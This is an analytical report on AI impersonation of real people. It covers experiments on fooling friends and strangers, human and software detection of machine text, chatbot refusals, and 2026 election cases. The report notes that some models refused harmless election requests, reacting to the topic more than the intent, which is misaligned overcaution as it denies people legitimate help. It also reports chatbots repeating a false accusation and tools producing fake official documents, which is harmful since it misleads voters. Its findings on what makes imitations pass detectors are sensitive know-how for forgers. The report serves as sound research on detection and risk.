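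| Partner | Material about the person | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | One sample chat and memory | 5.41% |
| o1, prompted | One sample chat and memory | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | One sample chat and memory | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 500 examples and memory | 25.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 4,000 examples and memory | 35.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Full message history, no memory | 42.11% |
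| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Full message history and memory | 44.44% |
| The real person | | 70.53% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. Judges mistook the real person for an AI in nearly three chats out of ten, so an imitation that nobody could distinguish from the original would pass about 70% of the time, not 100%. In an even mix of chats with the real person and chats with the best model, judges would be right in 63% of cases:

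(55.56% + 70.53%) / 2 ≈ 63%

Guessing would give 50%, so friends could tell the difference, but not reliably, even when they were looking for an AI. People usually aren't looking for one when they receive an ordinary message from a friend.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap between 25% and 44% to fine-tuning, but the models also had different amounts of material. The prompted models were given one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages, whereas the best fine-tuned models were trained on the person's message history. With 500 examples, the fine-tuned model led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 0.43 points, far less than the margin of error, although the paper's introduction suggests that such a model could exceed the best prompted ones. Still, a small open model matched Claude after training that cost less than $5.

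The prompted models wrote in an overly polished and enthusiastic tone, even when they included correct details about the person. The fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. Shi and colleagues think these abrupt changes come from the training messages, because friends often text about what is happening around them without explaining it.

### What memory added

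The memory system in *IMPersona* condensed up to 11 years of messages. A model first summarised conversations as individual memories, then combined related ones into larger memories, and then into general themes. Several memories of quiz tournaments, for example, might be grouped under the theme of competing in quizzes from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, a separate program searched the themes, opened the relevant ones and passed up to seven memories to the model writing the replies.

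Adding this system to the best fine-tuned model raised its pass rate by 2.3 points, well within the margin of error. The system may have helped on personal topics, where the average rating for how human the partner seemed rose from 3.50 to 4.17. On general topics, that rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. There were too few chats to rule out chance for either change. A fall on general topics would make sense, because the models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

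Most of the model's success therefore came from fine-tuning on the message history. A three-minute exchange leaves little time for questions about the past, so memory could matter more in a longer one.

Judges reliably caught the models by asking about recent events or about where their partner was at that moment. The models had no access to this information, although a person operating one could supply it. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI didn't work, because the models stayed in character.

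Judges who regularly texted the imitated person did better, but the closeness of the relationship did not predict how well they did. Even siblings and close friends had trouble if they seldom texted, evidently because knowing someone well in person doesn't tell you much about how they write.

### The same imitations before friends and strangers

The *Question Time* and *IMPersona* experiments differ in too many ways to show why public figures seem easier to impersonate. The model may know more about a famous target, and the judges may know less. The *Question Time* judges also didn't suspect an AI and read single answers instead of chatting. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the judges.

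A volunteer gave researchers about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in total, which they used to build five imitations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned the model in some versions, had it look up old messages or stored memories in others, and combined these approaches in two. The volunteer and all five imitations answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Judges ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

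Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. They ranked the volunteer's real answers first most often, and significantly preferred them to those of the best imitation. Five other judges were strangers who had read only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics. They significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answers.

The strangers preferred an imitation that used stored memories without fine-tuning, so its phrasing was close to that of an ordinary chatbot. The friends ranked imitations of this type lowest and favoured those that combined fine-tuning with old messages or memories. When asked about big and small cities, for example, one volunteer began their answer with just the words "Big cities", while the version with memories and no fine-tuning weighed up the attractions of both.

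The *Question Time* result was similar, in that people given a name and a short biography also preferred the model's text to the real person's. Strangers can check an answer only against a general idea of the person, which a complete, sensible answer fits well, whereas friends know how brief, blunt or odd the person can be.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, and the stored material helped more with opinions. Adding more message history raised automatic scores for similarity to the volunteer's own wording, but the scores levelled off after about eight years of messages, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since the older ones.

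The study covers one volunteer and 12 judges, and its significance tests treat the rankings as independent, although each judge supplied many. The exact differences are uncertain as a result. But both groups ranked the same kinds of answer, so the reversal between friends and strangers is hard to explain unless knowing the volunteer affected the rankings.

Who receives the forgery therefore probably matters more than how famous the public figure is. A senator's staff know how the senator writes and might reject a message that voters would accept. A bank employee who has never met a customer is in much the same position as the strangers in Guo and colleagues' study.

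### Friends impersonating friends

People can also imitate their friends, which gives a human baseline for the models. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, first tested this without AI, using ten groups of three people who knew each other well. In each round, one member chatted for up to ten minutes with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person, and then guessed which one was genuine. The guess was right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), not significantly better than chance.

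Judges weren't clearly more accurate in groups whose members knew each other very well, perhaps because closeness helps the impersonator as much as the judge. Among the three closest groups, the judges were right every time in two and wrong every time in the third.

The researchers then built an imitation of the paper's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the model no extra training, but supplied it with a personality test, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and the most relevant parts of an archive of 434,085 messages, which included both sides of his conversations. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that AI was involved.

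In ten rounds, the model competed with one of the author's friends, both pretending to be the author, and the judge chose the model seven times. In another 20 rounds, the model competed with the author, and judges chose the model seven times (35%). Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from 18% to 57%, so the model could be a poor imitation or one that his friends can't distinguish from him. The author was also handling two chats at once in those rounds, which may have made him write less like himself.

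This 35% isn't comparable with the 44.44% in *IMPersona*. Judges here had to choose between two partners, so a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. Judges in *IMPersona* assessed one partner and accepted the real person 70.53% of the time. Both results show that a model can sometimes fool some of a person's friends. All three experiments with friends used models from 2024, so current models might do better.

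When Wellyanto and colleagues asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it. Judges said the model overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same slangy greeting, and used one of his favourite expressions too early in the conversation. It also didn't push back when a friend called it incompetent, though the author would have.

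A large archive doesn't guarantee that a model will get a person's opinions right either. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 preregistered studies of digital copies of people, with each copy built from more than 500 of the person's survey answers. The copies' answers to new questions correlated only weakly with the people's own (r = 0.20). A model has less information to correct its guesses about a private person with no party affiliation or published record.

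The rules of the game protected the impersonators, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and risked losing their prize if they asked unrelated personal questions. Shared memories still came up. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been on a bachelor party. The model received the same exchange but did not respond to it.

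## Detection, refusals and real cases of impersonation

Several things can stop a forged statement from deceiving people. The model may refuse to write it, readers may suspect that a machine wrote it, and a newspaper or court may ask an expert to analyse the text. The forger also needs a way to reach people, such as an account, a list of phone numbers or a publication willing to print it.

### The signs readers look for

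Most people are poor at recognising machine-written text, partly because they look for the wrong signs. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or a language model had written a self-description for a job application, a dating profile or an Airbnb host page. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Paying people for accuracy didn't help (51.6%), and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right (51.2%).

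The participants' guesses weren't random, though, because different people tended to suspect the same texts. The researchers compared features of the texts with these guesses and with each text's true source.

| Feature of the text | Participants associated it with | Actually more common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human writing |
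| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | Human writing |
| "I" and "my" | Human writing | Neither |
| Family topics | Human writing | Neither |

A separate group of readers had marked which texts were nonsensical or repetitive. A rule based on those two signs alone would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants did worse because they also relied on misleading signs.

Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict people's guesses and used it to select AI-generated self-descriptions that people were likely to think were human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be written by humans, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written. The selected texts seemed more human without any improvement in the models that wrote them.

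Readers' ideas of how a particular person sounds may be no more reliable, to judge by the ratings of the *Question Time* imitations.

### Practised and unpractised readers

The models in those experiments predate ChatGPT, and some readers have since had years of practice with AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine native English speakers to judge whether nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or by AI. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles.

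Four of the nine readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones, so they were more or less guessing, although they felt confident. The other five often used language models for writing or editing, and they flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles and only 3.3% of the human-written ones.

These five then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, and some that the researchers had reworded to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong only once. Individuals were less reliable, and one recognised just 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those reworded to seem more human.

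The inexperienced readers made some of the same mistakes as the participants in the earlier experiments. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than machines. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse, and noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a larger and more recent study, seems to contradict this. It collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and concluded that humans cannot reliably tell machine writing from human writing. The evidence is weak for such a firm conclusion. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison with human writing rests on very few examples. The paper also gives a minimum of five judgments per participant, which is inconsistent with its total because 1,054 people would then have made at least 5,270.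 In addition, an average over the public can't rule out that a practised minority does well.

People may also judge who wrote a text partly by whether they believe it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly identified the source of 58.6% of fabricated AI texts but only 44.6% of truthful ones. If the same holds for imitations, a forged statement that fits what the politician usually says would attract less suspicion than a shocking one. That would be a problem for forgers, who have little reason to forge a statement that changes nobody's opinion of the politician.

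Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. Their experienced readers noticed overused words and formulaic structures, but a post of 30 or 40 words may contain neither, so even these readers could be much worse at recognizing AI-written posts.

### Forensic tests of imitations

Software can compare a doubtful text with genuine writing by the supposed author. Zeng and Nini tested six such verification methods on imitations by GPT-4o, using emails from 76 Enron employees, text messages and chats from 46 people, and tweets from 60. They prompted the model in four ways, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which it compared several plans and drafts.

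| Method | What it uses | Result with the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram tracing | Recurring sequences of nine characters | Mostly rejected them, with varying confidence |
| Ranking-based impostors | Whether the text is closer to the author's writing than to similar writing by others | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than real texts by other people |
| LambdaG | Grammar and function words | Mostly rejected them, but slightly less often than real texts by other people |
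| AdHominem | A neural network trained on pairs of texts | Often inconclusive |
| LUAR | Embeddings of an author's style | Rejected them more often than real texts by other people |
| STAR | Embeddings of an author's style | Rejected them most firmly |

The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple one. The methods' confidence was lowest for the emails and highest for the tweets.

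Zeng and Nini don't give plain error rates. They report how much more or less often each method rejected the imitations than it rejected genuine texts by someone other than the supposed author:

relative change = (imitations rejected − other people's texts rejected) / other people's texts rejected

All the quantities on the right are percentages of the texts tested. With the Enron emails, the change was +69% for LUAR and +40% for n-gram tracing. These figures are less reassuring than they look. No method can reject more than 100% of the imitations, so LUAR can have rejected at most 59% of the emails by other people:

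100% / 1.69 ≈ 59%

By the same calculation, n-gram tracing rejected at most 71%. On this material, LUAR would have wrongly accepted at least four in ten ordinary emails by somebody else. So a method that is good at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations can still be poor at telling two people apart.

The likely reason is that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the real people's. Individuals reuse the same words and phrases, and n-gram tracing measures this repetition. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR were partly detecting AI text instead of checking the author. If so, these two methods may offer less protection against a model whose writing is closer to ordinary human prose.

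Within each genre, GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every target author. This keeps the content constant, but the results for emails therefore depend on a single text. The study tested only prompting. Fine-tuning worked better in the experiments with novelists and with friends' text chats, and it is not yet known how well these forensic methods would detect fine-tuned imitations. Zeng and Nini also didn't test the imitations on human readers, and they warn that a message could deceive a relative even if software rejects it.

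### Why short posts are hard to check

A verification method learns an author's habits from genuine samples, so it can't work without them. It also needs enough of the questioned text. For the tweets, Zeng and Nini used samples of 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 tokens of questioned writing per author, where a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark. They had to join many tweets together to reach those lengths.

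The likelihood ratio explains why length matters. Suppose each sentence in a message is 1.2 times as probable if the named person wrote it as if somebody else did. One sentence is then almost worthless as evidence. If the sentences are independent, their ratios multiply:

- 1 sentence: 1.2
- 10 sentences: 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6
- 30 sentences: 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237

A longer text gives more evidence of who wrote it, though the evidence grows more slowly than it would if one writer's sentences were independent of each other. An expert could therefore be unable to say much about who wrote a forged post of two sentences, even if the imitation is bad.

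Detectors that look for AI writing in general have the same difficulty. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained one on documents from the British and Swedish parliaments. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of single paragraphs that people had written for the UK parliament, but only 0.13% of complete UK texts from 2021.

Writing samples are easy to find for a politician who has published hundreds of articles, although staff may have written some of them. For a private individual, samples usually have to come from personal correspondence. Someone who receives a suspicious message from a friend may have years of earlier messages to compare it with, while a journalist who sees a screenshot of it has none.

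Some recent models can name a text's author without being given samples of the author's other writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When its stated confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

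This works only for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it and named none of the writers. Such a model might help to check whether a much-published politician wrote a doubtful statement. However, a good imitation might well mislead it, and Desai and colleagues tested only genuine texts. Rewriting a text with AI only partly hid its author because the content still gave clues, and a forger can copy a politician's favourite subjects more easily than the style.

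### Detectors of machine text

Another check tests whether a machine wrote the text, regardless of the supposed author. Herbold and colleagues ran such a classifier on the *Question Time* answers, and it separated GPT-4 Turbo's answers from the panellists' with 89% accuracy. People in their study had found the generated answers more authentic, so the classifier picked up differences that readers either missed or didn't mind. The task was fairly easy, however, because it compared a model's finished prose with transcribed speech. A forged press release would be harder to tell from a real one.

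An accuracy of 89% is also too low for routine checks when forgeries are rare. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 statements, of which 100 are machine-written forgeries and the rest are genuine and written by people.

| Detector | Forgeries caught | Genuine statements flagged | Share of flagged statements that are forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate on both | 89 | 1,089 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, error rate on older texts | 97 | 1 | 99% |
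| Gemini 4 Carbon, error rate on recent news | 97 | 50 | 66% |

Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written. It did about as well as Pangram, a leading commercial detector, though one of the researchers works for the company that sells Pangram. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human, but some of those may have been AI-written.

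Detection by software has improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. Older studies that describe AI text as undetectable are therefore out of date for software, at least on long texts (documents in the full collection averaged 751 words).

Carbon's accuracy dropped to 79% on texts where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose. A forger who wants to attribute a specific statement to a politician would work in much the same way. But the category also includes human texts that a model had barely changed, so the 79% figure may make fully generated forgeries seem harder to detect than they are.

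Deliberate changes to a text can make detectors less reliable, some much more than others. Fine-tuning the model that writes the text can do the same, as with the imitations of novelists. A text that passes a detector may therefore still be machine-written.

### What models refuse to write

Developers can intervene before any text is written by training a model to refuse. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) introduced DisElect, a collection of 2,200 malicious requests and 50 harmless ones, set in the UK. Most of the 13 models tested broadly complied with the malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless requests about elections, which suggests that they were reacting more to the subject than to the intention. They were also more likely to refuse when asked to write from a right-wing perspective.

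Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, put false election claims to six newer chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. However, every image, audio and video tool the center tested produced convincing fakes, including a government memo on official-looking letterhead.

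The test doesn't quite support Ahmed's conclusion that companies have already dealt with election disinformation in text, because a chatbot that refuses to agree with a false claim may still write one on request. For example, it could correct a user who believes that voting machines are rigged, and then write a speech for a fictional candidate who believes the same. DisElect tested whether models write disinformation, so comparing its results with this test's doesn't show that models have improved.

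The Brennan Center also found that safeguards were inconsistent. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a label marking a document as fictional, while a faster version removed it. OpenAI had fixed this by October, when ChatGPT mostly answered such requests with cartoons. That same month, Meta's chatbot produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Some tools left out only the most incriminating detail. Ahmed argues that this is a weak barrier because another tool can add the detail back.

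Companies' rules on elections also seem to vary. Ahmed quotes Grok's reply to the testers that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". A chatbot can be wrong about its developer's policy, so the reply is poor evidence of the actual rules, but it suggests that the model wasn't applying a rule against election disinformation.

Rules against impersonation are also hard to apply because whether a request is acceptable often depends on whether the person being imitated has agreed, which the model can't verify. A speechwriter, a satirist and a forger may all ask for the same 200 words in a senator's voice. GPT-4 Turbo refused none of the *Question Time* imitations. Refusals don't stop people who run an open model on their own computers, like the small one that did best in the *IMPersona* chats.

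### Whose identity is at stake

News reports often use "impersonation" for several things. The table classifies four cases from 2026 by whose identity the text used and whether that person had agreed.

| Case | Identity | Agreement | Main contribution of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbots | A real candidate | Yes | The whole conversation |
| Iranian news operation | Seven invented journalists | Nobody to ask | Articles that editors would accept |
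| Ads about James Talarico | A real candidate | No | A script for a realistic video |
| Parliamentary documents | The politician submitting them | Presumably | Routine drafting |

Only the Talarico ads put words in a real person's mouth without permission, and in that case the quality of the writing mattered least.

### Chatbots that text voters as the candidate

In the 2026 US midterm campaign, several firms sold chatbots that exchange text messages with voters in a candidate's voice. *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns* (Prior, 2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. One firm, Convos, said it had signed up about half of its target of more than 100 campaigns. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million messages during the year and held 20,000 to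 30,000 conversations. Both firms have a commercial interest in the figures they reported. Even if Vector Political's figures are right, most people who received a message probably never answered.

The campaign authorises these chatbots, so they are more like a speechwriter or a volunteer with a script than a forger. A voter can still be misled about who is replying. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is communicating with a virtual assistant.

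This case relies more on text than the others because there is no voice or video. But the text probably doesn't have to match the candidate's style very closely, since most voters, like the strangers in earlier experiments, don't know how the candidate writes. They mainly need a quick answer to their question, and Convos promises one within 30 seconds.

The campaign also supplies what a forger would lack, such as contact lists and public standing. The campaign's main risk is losing control of the content. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a company that provides campaign tools to progressives, warned that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which would then appear in the candidate's voice.

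### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed, the operators were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic".

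The quality of the text mattered, since an editor could have rejected a clumsy article. But the operators didn't have to imitate a real person's style, like a forger who writes letters from invented constituents. Authorship verification can't expose the deception in such a case, because all the known samples come from the same operators. An editor would learn more by phoning the supposed author or checking their employment history.

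The outlets provided the readers and much of the credibility. Russian operations had already used this approach without modern language models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*, they placed articles by a false persona on independent news sites in 2016, and in 2020 they recruited real freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for. With a language model, a few operators can supply seven invented writers with fluent copy, which would previously have taken more staff or people willing to write for an unknown employer.

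### Words and accusations against James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was impersonated more directly. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes six AI-made advertisements by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit group. In one, a lifelike imitation of Talarico in a dress sings about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. In another, the imitation appears as a dishevelled street preacher and calls Jesus a radical feminist.

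People viewed the song millions of times. Its script is a parody with a few rhyming lines, which anyone could have written without a language model. It doesn't imitate how a candidate normally talks. The realism comes from the moving image of a recognisable person. If the group had published the same words as a written statement by Talarico, presumably few readers would have believed it.

Tuquero reports how many people saw the song but not how many thought it was real. Many viewers may have taken it as satire and still formed a worse opinion of the candidate or a false idea of his positions. Asking viewers only whether they thought the song was real would miss that effect.

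A later video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. It is sometimes mentioned alongside these ads, but it did not include fake footage of him speaking. An account on X posted it on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, and more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

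In this case, the claim spread mainly because of the account's reach and the timing, but chatbots also helped. The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to people who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a lack of reliable reporting at that point, which left the chatbots with little to draw on except the rumour. It says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 had planned for this. People who got the claim from a chatbot could not judge whether the original video looked or sounded right.

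### Politicians who use AI themselves

Politicians also publish machine-written text under their own names. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the UK and Sweden were machine-written. However, the underlying study, by Suvanto and colleagues, analysed written statements from the UK and motions (written proposals by members) from Sweden, and deliberately excluded transcripts of spoken contributions.

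The researchers trained their detector on texts from before 2021 and on versions that Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote from summaries of those texts. They applied it to 4,209 newer UK texts and 13,565 newer Swedish ones. The table gives the UK results.

| Year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
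| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% |

In the Swedish parliament's 2025–2026 session, the detector flagged 6.5% of whole motions and at least one paragraph in 9.4%.

The results depend heavily on which column is used. The 15% refers to statements with at least one suspicious paragraph, and the average UK statement has about 12 paragraphs, any of which could be flagged wrongly. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* lists 3.5% of the 2022 texts as containing AI writing, but ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of November that year, so nearly all of these must be false alarms. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* mentions only one incorrect assessment, which matches the test on whole texts, not the one on paragraphs.

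A rough correction assumes that the false-alarm rate has stayed at its 2021 level:

(15.45 − 2.35) / (100 − 2.35) ≈ 13%

The increase is therefore probably real, but the exact share is uncertain. People who read a lot of AI text may also start to write more like it, which would cause more false alarms.

Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for mentions of AI tools and found that none disclosed using them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling documents written with AI, but its guidelines aren't binding. The detector can't show whether the politician or an aide used the model, or how carefully anyone checked its output.

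This is authorised use, since politicians have long put their names to text that other people drafted. The documents are formal and fairly uniform, so a model can write them without imitating a personal style, and their authority comes from the official record. But the practice makes forgeries harder to expose. If a detector flags a doubtful statement attributed to a minister, that no longer shows it was forged, because the minister's own office may have written it with the same model.
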